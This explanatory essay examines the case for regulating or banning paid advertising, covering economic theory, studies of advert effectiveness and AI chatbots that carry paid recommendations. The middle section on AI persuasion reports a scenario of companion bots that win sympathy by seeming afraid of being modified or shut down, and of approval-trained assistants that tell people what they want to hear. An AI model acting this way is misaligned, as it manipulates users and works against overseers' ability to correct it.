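# Regulating or Banning Paid Advertising in Response to Persuasive Technology: Precedents and Arguments

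## What would it mean to ban paid advertising?

Paid advertising is a message promoting a product, service or cause that one party pays another to deliver to an audience. Businesses, charities and political campaigns all buy it, and it funds much of what people read, watch and use online for free. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), a paper on persuasion by AI systems, puts worldwide spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, roughly 0.75 per cent of world output. Governments have restricted advertising piecemeal for decades. AI chatbots now carry adverts too, and some people want further restrictions, with a few calling for a complete ban.

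### What counts as paid advertising

A bakery might hang a sign over its door, rent a billboard on the ring road, pay an influencer to praise its sourdough, and pay a chatbot company to have its chatbot name the bakery when someone nearby asks where to find good bread. The billboard, the influencer's post and the chatbot's recommendation are paid advertising, because in each case an outside party takes money to show the bakery's message to the public. The sign is not paid advertising, because the bakery paid someone to paint it but pays nobody to display it.

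The same test does not cover the catalogue on the bakery's website, a customer who tells a neighbour about the rye loaf, a newspaper review that the bakery did not buy, or a resident who campaigns for people to shop locally. Any of these might sell more bread than the billboard. The test depends only on the transaction behind a message, not on how persuasive the message is.

A law that bans paid advertising would have to settle whether wages and gifts count as payment. A bakery might, for example, employ a shop assistant who recommends its buns, pay a student by the hour to hand out leaflets, or give an influencer free cake but no money.

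Existing laws define advertising differently. The Digital Services Act (European Union, 2022), which regulates online platforms and other internet intermediaries, comes close to the payment test. It defines an advertisement as information designed to promote anyone's message, commercial or not, that an online platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. This covers a post that the bakery or a charity pays a social network to promote. It does not cover the billboard, which is not on a platform, and it probably does not cover the influencer, whose fee does not pass through the platform. (The Act handles influencers separately, by requiring platforms to give users a way to declare that their posts are commercial.) Older European law on misleading advertising instead defines advertising by its purpose, as any representation made in the course of a trade to promote the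 supply of goods or services. A ban that used this older definition would apply to the sign over the bakery's door but not to a political party's paid commercial.

### From disclosure to a total ban

The mildest restriction is disclosure, which lets an advert run as long as the audience is told what it is. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must label each advert as such and show on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main criteria used to select the person seeing it. In the United States, political advertisers must identify themselves in television adverts, as the essay *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* (Schneier on Security, December 2020) notes.

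Limits on content rule out particular claims. According to EU Monitor's summary, *Directive 2006/114*, European law forbids adverts that mislead or may mislead their recipients, so the bakery may not call its flour organic when it isn't. Limits on targeting restrict the use of data about individual people to choose an advert's audience. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from targeting adverts with profiles built on sensitive data, such as health or religion, and from showing any profile-based adverts to people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The bakery could still advertise its gluten-free loaf to the whole town, but a platform could not pick out the residents whose data suggests coeliac disease.

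A product ban forbids advertising for one kind of good. The United States, for example, has banned cigarette commercials on television and radio since 1971. That ban was partial, since tobacco companies could move their advertising spending to magazines and billboards. A comprehensive ban covers nearly all media at once.

A place ban prohibits advertising in one kind of space, whatever the product. São Paulo's is the best known. Blue Labyrinths' *What would life look like without advertising* (2015) reports that within a year about 15,000 billboards came down, shops had to shrink or remove their signs, and handing out pamphlets in public became illegal. The ban covered signs like the bakery's own, which the payment test exempts, but not paid posts on phone screens.

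The strongest option is a total ban. *Outlawing advertising is the best thing we can do for our world* (Toohey, 2025) reports one such proposal, by the writer Kōdō Simone, to make all advertising illegal. The order from mild to strong is only rough, because a rule's effect depends on the business. For example, a billboard ban would hardly affect a bakery whose customers all find it online, but a strict rule on targeting might harm it considerably.

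### Why people respond to adverts

Whether any of these restrictions helps the public depends on why people respond to advertising. Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, explains that economists were late to study this question because nineteenth-century theory assumed buyers had fixed tastes and full knowledge of prices and quality. Such buyers would have no reason to respond to an advert. Economists have since developed three accounts, each of which relaxes these assumptions in a different way.

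On the informative view, buyers lack knowledge and adverts supply it. George Stigler argued in 1961 that shops can charge different prices for the same thing because finding the cheapest takes time. Adverts shorten the search, which narrows the price differences. Customers who know the prices switch more readily, which pushes sellers to compete. Adverts also let a new bakery make itself known in a town that has bought its bread elsewhere for years. Phillip Nelson extended the argument in the 1970s to adverts with no facts in them, such as a smiling baker and a logo. A bakery whose customers come back earns more from each first visit, so it has more reason to advertise, and the heavily advertised bread tends to be the bread worth trying. This step is shakier because, as Richard Schmalensee objected, bad bread may be cheaper to make, so the bad baker could profit most from an extra sale. Someone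 who accepts the informative view will want rules against lying and little else, because a ban would make shopping harder and protect established firms from competition.

The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, holds that adverts change what people want. On this view, they attach customers to a brand, which lets its owner charge more and forces newcomers to spend heavily to overcome the reputations that established brands have bought. In 1928 Dorothea Braithwaite worked out when a buyer could still benefit. As an invented example, suppose a woman buys one loaf a week at £3. She doesn't buy a second because it would be worth only £2 to her. A billboard then convinces her that the second loaf is worth £4, and she buys it. Measured by her original tastes, she now loses £1 a week. If advertising also let the bakery bake in bulk and cut its price to £2.80,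 she would save 20p on the first loaf but lose 80p on the second. She would gain overall only if the price fell below £2.50. Braithwaite concluded that, judged by people's original tastes, advertising of this kind can benefit them only if the price falls, and a small fall may not be enough. Readers persuaded by this will look favourably on banning paid advertising for particular products, or altogether.

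Stigler returned to the subject with Gary Becker in 1977 and helped to found the complementary view. In this view, tastes stay fixed and the advert is part of what the buyer enjoys. Bread from the bakery that everyone has seen on the billboard may carry some prestige, which she is willing to pay for. If so, the second loaf really is worth £4 to her once the billboard is up, and she gains £1 a week, whereas in Braithwaite's account she loses £1. Sales figures cannot show which account is right, since she buys the same loaf in both. The difference is whether we judge her welfare by the tastes she had before the advert or by the value she gets after it.

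The complementary view gives little reason to interfere with television adverts. Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1993 that people who dislike these adverts still accept them in exchange for the programme. But people get nothing in exchange for seeing an advert on a passing bus, and Bagwell suggests that advertising people cannot avoid may, like pollution, be in excessive supply. The complementary view can therefore also support removing adverts from the streets.

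Studies of whether advertising reduces competition have produced mixed results. Lester Telser compared 42 consumer-goods industries in 1964 and found only a very weak link between heavy advertising and domination by a few large firms. In food, soap and cosmetics, market shares shifted more where firms advertised more. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson later studied 41 industries and found higher profits where advertising was heavier, which they took as a sign that advertising kept competitors out. The link could equally arise because profitable firms can afford more advertising, or gain more from each sale it brings. Bagwell reviewed half a century of such work and concluded that no single view holds in all settings. Macmillan's textbook *The Economics of Advertising* adds that economics alone cannot determine which adverts are good, all things considered.

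This is a problem for a total ban, whose defenders have to show that the informative part of advertising is small or that something else could replace it. Some of them argue from autonomy instead. Practical Ethics' *A world without advertising* (2012) contrasts a notice for a Cub Scout jumble sale, which tells villagers something useful, with most advertising, which leads people to buy for reasons they would reject if they saw them clearly. This objection is serious, and it would hold even if prices didn't change. But whether an advertisement is useful or manipulative is a different question from whether it is paid for, since a bakery that pays the local paper to print its opening hours is informing people much as the Cub Scouts did.

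### How advertising entered the debate on AI

Persuasive technology is any system designed or used to change what people believe or do, such as targeted social media feeds and chatbots. Writers on AI risk took up the subject about two years before ChatGPT's release, and at first treated advertising as a side issue.

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished between tools that choose what people read, tools that talk to the target directly, tools that coach a human persuader during a conversation, and tools that analyse audiences, as political campaigns already do. Kokotajlo's main fear was that the tools would help ideologies keep their followers and win new ones, leaving society worse at noticing and solving its problems. The post briefly mentioned advertising, alongside scams and state propaganda, as an obvious use. Kokotajlo expected progress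 to be slow and defences to improve as well, and labelled the whole post speculation.

The Schneier on Security essay, published a month later, focused more on commerce. It asked, for example, whether a cosmetics company should be free to lower a woman's self-esteem with one advert and then sell to her with the next. It also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when American regulators declared subliminal advertising illegal even though the hidden images that had alarmed the public were mostly a hoax. Regulators have therefore acted against a persuasive technique before without good evidence that it worked, and the essay warned against overstating what newer techniques can do.

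*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) described a scenario in which companies offer AI companions free of charge and marketers pay to have the companions promote their brands. Barnes thought people were hard to sway in a short exchange with a stranger, but saw a danger in long acquaintance, because a companion might come to influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner does. Barnes gave a 30 per cent chance that developers could build a companion this influential at least a year before AI became capable of long-range strategic planning, but called these numbers very made-up. One possible response was to learn to distinguish manipulative systems from usefully informative ones, so that society could ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them.

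Burtell and Woodside describe a case much like the bakery's. A user tells a virtual romantic partner that they are hungry and asks what to get for dinner, and the chatbot names a restaurant that has paid for "airtime". Unlike a celebrity endorsement, which gives millions of people the same message, the chatbot's recommendation can be tailored to one user. They also identify a gap in ordinary consumer law. American regulators do not police vague boasts such as "the best product ever", presumably because people discount them when they come from an advertiser, but people may not discount the same words from an assistant they trust.

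All of these are early statements of concern, written with little evidence on how well chatbots persuade. None explains in detail how a ban on payment would work.

### What a ban on payment would reach

Such a ban would cover the restaurant's airtime and the marketers' payments to companion companies. If it applied to causes as well as products, it would also cover a political campaign that bought favourable remarks about its candidate. Burtell and Woodside doubt that anyone could prohibit AI persuasion as such, because almost anything can persuade. They mention the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of winning goodwill for the country. A prohibition that broad would cover much of AI or leave large loopholes. The response that Barnes discusses requires a reliable way to separate manipulation from information. A ban on payment would avoid both problems because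 the regulator would look for a contract or a transfer of money, which is easier to define, though the parties may hide it.

A ban on paid advertising would not cover persuasion that has no sponsor. A government can run its own propaganda bots, or order the companies under its control to tune their assistants to the official line, without buying any advertising. A developer can also persuade on its own behalf, and so could any other business that built a chatbot. Barnes imagines companies threatened with regulation whose companion bots win sympathy by seeming afraid of being modified or shut down. As with the bakery's sign, nobody is paid to carry the message, because the business is promoting itself on its own premises. But passers-by know whose sign they are reading, while the user of a companion may have no idea that its maker has a stake in the conversation.

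AI systems can persuade people without anyone intending it. Barnes warned that developers who train assistants on users' approval can end up with systems that tell people what they want to hear and confirm their mistakes. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's language model LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had never intended. Because of cases like this, Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant it to happen. Banning adverts would remove one incentive to keep people talking to an AI companion for hours, but companies that sell subscriptions would still have an incentive to do so.

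Burtell and Woodside add that if governments bar commercial actors from some kinds of persuasive AI, persuasive power may shift towards states and criminals. Their warning is about access to the technology, so it applies less to a ban on paid advertising, which would leave companies free to build and use persuasive AI. It still applies in part, because a ministry that runs its own chatbot doesn't need a sponsor and so wouldn't be affected by the ban.

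## How could restricting advertising protect markets and consumers?

A ban on paid advertising would leave the ministry's chatbot running but remove most of the advertising people see today. Supporters argue that restrictions would stop firms spending money to cancel out each other's adverts, stop producers creating the wants they satisfy, protect people's ability to choose for themselves, make room for new firms, and remove a reason to build products that are hard to stop using. Economists have measured how much conventional adverts change what people buy, and the effects are smaller than several of these arguments require.

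### Wasteful rivalry

Suppose a town has two bakeries, and each earns £50,000 a year if neither advertises. Billboards in this town mostly move customers from one bakery to the other. The table shows what a bakery earns after paying for any billboards.

| | Rival does not advertise | Rival advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery does not advertise** | £50,000 | £20,000 |
| **Bakery advertises** | £60,000 | £30,000 |

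Whatever the rival does, the bakery earns £10,000 more by advertising. The rival faces the same choice, so both advertise and each earns £30,000, instead of the £50,000 each would earn if neither advertised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The owners could promise each other to take the billboards down, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and competition law might forbid the deal. A ban stops both from advertising and raises each business's profit by £20,000. Economics teachers often use the 1971 US ban on broadcast cigarette adverts to illustrate this.

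It is much less clear that the bakeries' customers would gain. A billboard costs the same however many loaves a bakery sells, so an owner who stops paying for one has no direct reason to charge less per loaf. Prices might fall if the billboards had mainly built loyalty, or rise if they had mainly told people what bread cost. The table also leaves out any third baker who wants to open in the town and needs a way to tell people.

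The £20,000 that each bakery spent was not simply wasted, either. If the bakeries had bought radio spots instead of billboards, the money would have helped to pay for programmes, and a ban would let the owners keep it at listeners' expense. The rivalry argument therefore explains why established firms might welcome a ban. To show that the public should welcome one too, supporters of a ban need evidence about its effects on prices, new firms and whatever the advertising was funding.

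### Manufactured wants

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that rich societies overrate the benefits of producing more. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued that producers create, partly through advertising, many of the wants they then satisfy. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. If the man did not create the demons, it makes sense to find him the goods he craves. But if he bred them himself, and feeding them only stirs them up, Galbraith suggested he might ask whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

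According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Galbraith argued that a want cannot justify producing something if the production itself created that want. He accepted that there was a good case for satisfying other wants, even those with bizarre or immoral origins.

Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1961 article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", which the Mises Institute (2025) republished. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from those around them, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he argued that it doesn't follow that learned wants are unimportant. Nobody is born wanting to hear a string quartet, and composers do much to create the demand for their own music, yet few people would call music worthless for that reason.

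Hayek's reply works against Galbraith's general claim. It shows that a critic of the demand for orange squash has to find something wrong with it besides its origin in advertising, but some wants that advertisers create may still not be worth satisfying.

Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman showed how to criticise taste-changing adverts without judging the tastes. Suppose a bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week at £3 each. Each loaf costs £2 to make, so the bakery makes a weekly profit of £1,000. A campaign costing £150 a week makes people keener on its bread, and it now sells 1,050 loaves a week at £3.10. Its profit after paying for the campaign is £1,005, so the owner runs the campaign.

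We can now add up everyone's gains and losses, taking the customers' new tastes at face value. The bakery collects an extra £100 by charging 10p more for the 1,000 loaves it was already selling, but its customers lose the same £100. The only net gain comes from the 50 extra loaves. If the people who eat them value them at £3.15 each on average, those loaves are worth £57.50 more than they cost to make. The campaign cost £150, so society lost £92.50 overall, even though the bakery gained £5.

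Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that firms advertise too much in a wide range of plausible conditions, whether the market has one seller, a few, or many with slightly different products. This holds even if profits count as a benefit and welfare is judged by people's tastes after seeing the adverts. Braithwaite, by contrast, measured the loss by the buyer's original tastes, so a sceptic could answer that those tastes no longer matter.

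In a comment on *Advertising and Welfare* two years later, Carl Shapiro (1980) pointed out that the calculation assumes the first 1,000 loaves were already going to the people who would value them most after the campaign. This is unlikely with more than one customer. For example, a man may ignore the billboard and stop buying when the price rises to £3.10, while a woman who would not have paid £3 before the campaign now thinks a loaf is worth £4. The loaf goes to her instead of him, which is a gain judged by tastes after the campaign. If the campaign moves enough loaves this way, it could be worth its cost after all.

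Even without Shapiro's correction, Dixit and Norman's result gives limited support to a ban. It concerns adverts that raise prices, and it shows that firms buy too much advertising, not that the right amount is none. A tax could reduce the excess while leaving the rest.

### Autonomy

A person can be happy with a new taste and still object to how she acquired it. In a Practical Ethics essay, the philosopher Roger Crisp gives the example of a man buying after-shave. The man might choose one for its smell, its price or its effect on his skin. Instead, he buys one because he has seen many adverts that show it alongside someone surfing, and he now associates it with excitement. Crisp thinks the man would not accept the surfer as a reason if he noticed the influence. On this view, the advert works like a subliminal image, even though the man saw every frame of it.

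Crisp considers several defences of persuasive advertising. A man may enjoy an after-shave more because of what the adverts associate it with, but this will not satisfy anyone who values autonomy for its own sake. Advertising may encourage growth, but Crisp doubts that rich countries benefit much from more of it. Adverts also pay for newspapers and exhibitions, but Crisp considers this benefit insignificant compared with the damage to autonomy. He recommends a one-year worldwide ban on persuasive advertising to see how much people miss it, though he admits that philosophers' suggestions do not have to be feasible.

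Robert Arrington, another philosopher, had defended advertisers in a 1982 article, "Advertising and Behavior Control". He argued that a desire is a person's own if she is content to have it when she thinks about it, and most people who buy an advertised product do not disown the desire afterwards. He also distinguished influence from control. To control a buyer, an advertiser would have to set out to secure every condition needed for the purchase. Advertisers usually just find people who already want to look young or attractive and suggest a product. A buyer with a good reason to refuse, such as overdue rent, could still refuse.

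Crisp replied to Arrington in 1987 that someone who doesn't know how an advert has influenced her never gets the chance to decide whether to go along with it. They disagree about a man who buys an after-shave, learns how the surfer in its advert influenced him, and buys it again anyway. Arrington thinks the desire is plainly the man's own, while Crisp can accept that the second purchase is autonomous, but not the first. Crisp's view suggests a remedy short of a ban, which is to tell people how the technique works so that they can decide for themselves. This will not help much if they have forgotten about it by the time they reach the shop.

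Charity appeals are a difficult case for Crisp. A reader of his essay asked about television appeals, which use music and pictures to get people to donate. Crisp replied that viewers probably know the programme will play on their emotions, and that giving non-autonomously is better than not giving at all. His second point weighs autonomy against results, and anyone who does that for charities has to be willing to do it for after-shave adverts too. The weighing then depends on how strongly adverts influence people, which has to be measured.

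### Barriers to new firms

Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1950 that advertising tends to concentrate markets. A large firm can afford more advertising, which brings it more customers and lets it afford still more. Joe Bain, who studied barriers to entry in twenty American industries in the 1950s, found that customers' attachment to established brands was among the most important barriers. A newcomer has to undercut an established brand or outspend it, so the established brand can keep its price somewhat above cost without attracting competitors.

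The US Federal Trade Commission once treated the strength of the ReaLemon bottled lemon juice brand, combined with competitive pricing, as a means of illegally excluding rivals. In 1983 the Supreme Court set the ruling aside at the government's request, after officials appointed under President Reagan had changed the Commission's position.

Critics of the barrier argument think it compares real markets with an imaginary one. *An "Austrian" Refutation of the Monopoly Power Arguments Against Advertising* describes advertising as selling through the mass media, in markets where buyers never know everything and products always differ. On this account, an established brand's reputation is no more unfair than a shopkeeper's good name. A newcomer also needs advertising more than an established brand does, and a ban would leave existing reputations in place while removing one of the quickest ways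 to challenge them.

Supporters of a ban answer that newcomers now have other ways to become known. The Conversation's *Advertising is obsolete* points out that the internet already gives people product information without adverts. The blog post *Why We Should Ban Advertising* adds that Google grew because people recommended it, and that Tesla ran no adverts for over a decade. But these examples include only companies that succeeded, and nobody can list the good products that failed because too few people heard about them. Online reviews are also more useful to a shopper who is already looking for something, such as a sourdough bakery, than to one who doesn't know the product exists.

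### The incentive to hold attention

Kōdō Simone's 2025 proposal to outlaw all advertising rests more on what adverts fund than on how they affect buyers. lennxa's *What If We Made Advertising Illegal?* reproduces the opening lines, in which Simone predicts that a ban would instantly remove the financial incentive to create addictive digital content and make clickbait and affiliate marketing worthless overnight. Simone also expects that Instagram and TikTok would lose their economic foundation and that Facebook, X, Google and YouTube would no longer exist in their current forms, and counts all of these effects as benefits.

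A hypothetical video app that shows one advert every five minutes and earns a penny for each makes 12p for each extra hour someone watches. If the app charges £5 a month instead, an extra hour brings in nothing directly and costs money to stream. The company still wants subscribers to find the app worth renewing, but someone who enjoys watching for twenty minutes a day pays as much as someone who cannot stop.

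The effect would be smaller than Simone suggests, because adverts are not the only way to make money from attention. Games companies sell extra lives and virtual clothes to people who keep playing, and betting apps take a share of what people stake. Heavy users may also be the most likely to renew a subscription. People who want fame or political influence would keep writing misleading headlines without advertising revenue. Simone includes state propaganda in the ban, calling it advertising for the state, but a ban on paid advertising would not cover propaganda on a government's own channels.

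*Why We Should Ban Advertising* repeats Simone's predictions but then proposes milder measures than a full ban: banning targeted adverts and adverts in public spaces, forcing platforms to disclose paid promotion, and taxing advertising revenue. The tax would affect the incentive most directly. At 50 per cent, it would cut the value of the viewer's extra hour from 12p to 6p, while taking down billboards would not change that value.

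A ban also removes free services that users like. Whether people would gain overall depends on how many would pay for a replacement, and on whether they consider the extra hour entertainment or lost time.

### How much television adverts sell

Economists usually measure how adverts affect purchases with the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent change in advertising. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Bradley Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated this elasticity for 288 established American brands of packaged goods by combining records of television adverts from 2010 to 2014 with weekly sales at 12,671 shops.

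Firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell well, so simply comparing sales with advertising overstates the effect of adverts. But firms buy as much as 80 per cent of television time well in advance, then fill in with whatever slots remain, some of which come in bundles. The exact week in which a town sees a brand's adverts is therefore partly accidental. The researchers used this partly accidental timing to test whether a shop sold more after weeks with more adverts, allowing for prices, the season and national trends. As a check, they compared counties on either side of the boundary between two television markets and got almost the same result.

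The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its television advertising would sell about 1 per cent more. The researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero for two thirds of brands. Earlier reviews of published studies reported averages above 0.15, but researchers may be more likely to publish large effects. A set of household experiments from the 1980s did not have this problem and found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products.

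Whether such small effects justify the spending depends on a rule that Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner derived in 1954. For a firm that maximises profit,

advertising spending ÷ sales revenue = advertising elasticity ÷ price elasticity,

where the price elasticity is the percentage fall in sales that follows a 1 per cent rise in price. If the advertising elasticity is 0.02 and the price elasticity is 2, the firm should spend 0.02 ÷ 2, or 1 per cent of its revenue, on advertising.

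A bakery chain with £10 million of sales might, for example, spend £100,000 on adverts. Suppose that spending 1 per cent more, or £1,000, would raise sales by 0.02 per cent, or £2,000. With a price elasticity of 2, the most profitable price is twice the cost of making the bread, so half of the new revenue would be profit before advertising costs. That £1,000 would only cover the extra spending on adverts. If the chain were already spending more than £100,000, further adverts would lose money.

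Shapiro and colleagues found a median price elasticity of about 1.6. Combined with their median advertising elasticity, this gives a target for advertising spending of roughly 0.9 per cent of revenue, but the median brand spent 2.8 per cent on television alone. The comparison is rough because the medians may come from different brands, and because shops rather than manufacturers set the final price. Assuming that manufacturers keep 30 per cent of the retail price as profit, the researchers calculated that only 12 per cent of brands made money on their advertising in an average week. About a third did better with their whole schedule of television adverts than they would have done with none, though for most brands the estimates were too uncertain to be sure either way.

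These findings count against the rivalry argument. In the prisoner's dilemma, a bakery needs a ban because it loses money if it stops advertising alone. But most of the 288 brands could apparently have raised their profits by cutting back alone. Adverts by a brand's biggest competitor, which should have hurt it, had an average effect close to zero, although this varied widely between brands. The waste seems to result more from misjudgment than from competitive pressure. The researchers suggest that marketing managers may fear for their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable, or may sincerely believe inflated estimates. If so, better measurement would save the money without a law.

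AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off?*, a reply from the advertising trade press, points out that adverts might also make customers less sensitive to price, so that brands can charge more. The profit calculations would miss this effect because they hold prices fixed. The argument is a reasonable defence of the marketing managers, but an odd one to offer the public, because Dixit and Norman thought adverts that raise prices were excessive.

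These small effects do less to weaken the argument that advertising creates a barrier to competitors. They suggest that this year's adverts will not keep a competitor out, but the study assumes that an advert's influence fades by a tenth each week and ignores it after a year. If fifty years of commercials have made a brand sell well everywhere, the method counts those sales as part of the shop's normal trade. The sample also consists mainly of established products, so it provides little evidence about what a newcomer would lose.

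### Why advertisers often don't know

In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) explain how large companies can go on paying for adverts that lose money. They analysed 25 experiments, costing $2.8 million in total, in which large American retailers and financial firms showed online adverts to some people, chosen at random, and not to others.

A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 per cent return, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, assuming that half of each sale was profit. But customers spent $7 on average over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a great deal. With that much variation, it takes a very large experiment to detect a 35-cent increase. An experiment with 2 million people would usually show that this successful campaign had an effect,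 but one with 200,000 would miss it about three times in four.

Ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to show reliably whether the adverts had any effect, and only three could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. The version published in 2015, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, reports a median confidence interval for the return that was more than 100 percentage points wide.

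Firms can make much larger errors if they skip the experiment and compare people who saw an advert with people who didn't. Suppose an advert costs half a cent to show and each sale it causes brings $30 of profit. It breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser chose an audience that was already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that choice creates a difference between the two groups 600 times as large as the advert's break-even effect. Lewis and Rao quote the president of a measurement company who recommended this kind of comparison and used it to report a 300 per cent improvement.

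eBay supplied an unusually clear example. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe what happened when the company switched off some of its search adverts. It had been paying for links that appeared when people searched for the word "eBay". Without them, 99.5 per cent of the lost visitors clicked on the free link instead. eBay then stopped its other Google adverts in about 30 per cent of American media markets and compared sales with the rest. Sales hardly moved, and the researchers put the average return on these adverts at minus 63 per cent. Regular customers accounted for most of the cost and would have come anyway. But people who were new to eBay, or rarely used it, did buy more when they saw an advert.

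This last result fits the informative view, since adverts worked on the people who had the most to learn. It also suggests that a ban would do eBay very little harm but might badly hurt a new auction site, because everyone is a new customer there.

### Advertising and life satisfaction

A woman who sees adverts for kitchens might like her own kitchen less even if she buys nothing, and sales figures would not show this. In *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues (2019) looked for such an effect in surveys of about a million people in 27 European countries. The surveys ran from 1980 to 2011 and asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very", according to the World Database of Happiness entry *Michel et al. (2019)*.

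Michel and colleagues found that life satisfaction tended to fall after a country's advertising spending rose. They allowed for people's own circumstances, lasting differences between countries, events that affected every country in the same year, and the business cycle. Andrew Oswald, one of the researchers, told *Harvard Business Review* in 2020 that a doubling of advertising spending would go with a fall of about 3 per cent in life satisfaction, roughly half the fall associated with divorce.

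That would be a large effect if advertising caused it. The study is less decisive than its million respondents make it sound, because advertising spending varies by country and year, not by person, which leaves only hundreds of useful comparisons. Other changes within a country, such as the spread of commercial television or easier consumer credit, could both raise advertising and lower satisfaction. In their summary, Michel and colleagues describe two opposing effects of adverts, which can help people choose better products but can also create desires that people cannot afford to satisfy. The national figures show only the balance of the two, so they cannot confirm that unmet desires explain the lower satisfaction.

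Still, this is the closest thing to a test of Galbraith's claim, which was about the combined effect of all advertising. A tiny elasticity for one brand of orange squash does not refute that claim, because advertising as a whole might persuade people that they need more things even if it has little effect on which brand they buy.

### If advertising is weak

The arguments for and against a ban both depend on how much advertising affects what people buy. If adverts barely affect it, they can't be doing much to override autonomy or manufacture wants, so a ban is less urgent. But they can't be conveying much useful information either, so people would lose little information if the adverts disappeared. If adverts are powerful, the harms and the benefits are both larger. It is inconsistent to argue for a ban by claiming both that adverts are useless and that people can't resist them. It is also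 inconsistent for the industry to tell advertisers that its adverts work while telling regulators that they don't.

A ban would have some drawbacks whether or not adverts work. American firms spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019, which paid for programmes even when the adverts sold nothing. One estimate that Shapiro and colleagues cite implies that American consumers would pay $135 billion a year to avoid losing television. Television would survive a ban, but viewers would have to pay for more of it directly or accept less.

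Simone's argument about incentives still holds for much the same reason. A video app earns money when it shows an advert, whether or not anyone buys the product, so it has reason to keep people watching as long as advertisers believe that adverts work. Lewis and Rao's results suggest that advertisers could go on believing this for a long time without finding out whether it is true. If they found out that adverts don't work, they would spend less, and both the addictive apps and the free programmes would lose money even without a ban.

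The effects of advertising also vary considerably around these averages. A tenth of the brands in the television study had estimated elasticities above 0.09, more than six times the median, although some of the highest estimates are probably due to chance. eBay's adverts had no effect on regular customers but some effect on new ones. Persuading one viewer in 6,000 matters little if the advert is for bread, but it matters more if the advert is for gambling and that viewer is a recovering gambler. These differences favour restrictions on particular products or audiences over a general ban, at least for adverts that show everyone the same message and cannot respond to the viewer, which are the only kind these studies measured.

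## What do consumers and competitors lose when advertising is restricted?

An advert that persuades one viewer in thousands can still be useful if it tells a shopper where bread is cheap or helps a new bakery find its first customers. Economists have studied how prices change when governments ban such adverts, and how small firms fare when adverts become harder to target. Adverts also pay for services that are free to use. Some people object to a ban even if it would cost nobody money, because it stops adults from doing business as they choose.

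### The cost of finding a good price

The informative view of advertising rests on how hard it can be to find a good price. Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) gives the example of 27 Chicago car dealers who quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet, even after some haggling.

Stigler worked out how many sellers a buyer should check. Suppose half the shops in a city charge $2 for an item and half charge $3. A woman who buys from the first shop she tries pays $2.50 on average. If she checks two shops and buys from the cheaper one, she pays $2.25 on average. Checking a third saves her another 12.5 cents, and a fourth about 6 cents. If she values the time each check takes at 15 cents, and she decides in advance how many to make, she should stop at two. A quarter of the time both shops will charge $3 and she will pay it, which is how the expensive shops stay in business.

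A shopper who sees an advert that lists prices can go straight to a shop that charges $2. On average, she saves 25 cents on the price and 15 cents' worth of time that she would have spent checking a second shop. If enough customers read the advert, the expensive shops have to cut their prices or close.

Stigler also explained why sellers pay for adverts even though readers want the information. He thought readers would pay more for a newspaper with adverts than for one without. But if sellers could print adverts for free, they would fill the paper with things nobody wanted to know. Charging them for space gives them a reason to print only what buyers find useful. A ban on payment would remove this incentive. Websites have more space than newspapers, but readers' attention is still limited. Many price-comparison sites take commission from the sellers they list, so a ban on paid advertising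 might close some of the services that could replace adverts.

### The price of glasses and liquor

In 1963 some American states banned all advertising of glasses, while others allowed it. *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses* (Benham, 1972) used a national survey to compare what people paid. Glasses cost $33.04 on average in states with a complete ban, 25 per cent more than the $26.34 average in states with no restrictions. Allowing for buyers' income, age, sex and family size made the gap slightly larger.

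Other comparisons in the study gave very different figures. People in North Carolina, which had a strict ban, paid more than twice as much as people in Texas and Washington DC. But North Carolina also had other laws that tended to raise prices. For glasses and an eye test together, the price gap between states with and without a ban was only about 10 per cent.

Benham found signs that the bans raised prices by keeping out large, low-priced sellers, which need customers from a wide area and must advertise to reach them. Firms and clinics supplied 36 per cent of customers where the law allowed adverts, but 15 per cent where it banned them. Several chains told Benham they would not enter a market where they could not advertise.

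Optometrists argued that the chains sold worse glasses. The survey had not recorded quality, so Benham visited 19 shops in 1971 and asked each the price of the same lens and frame. The price averaged $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising, and $25.90 in Texas, which did not. This makes quality an unlikely explanation for the price difference, but states that restrict advertising may differ from other states in unmeasured ways. Benham suggested that a better test would follow prices as a law changed.

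In 1996, the US Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices. *The Effect of Price Advertising on Prices* (Milyo and Waldfogel, 1999) tracked the prices of 33 drinks at 115 shops before and after the ruling. About half the shops were in neighbouring Massachusetts, where price adverts were already legal, to show how prices would have moved without the ruling.

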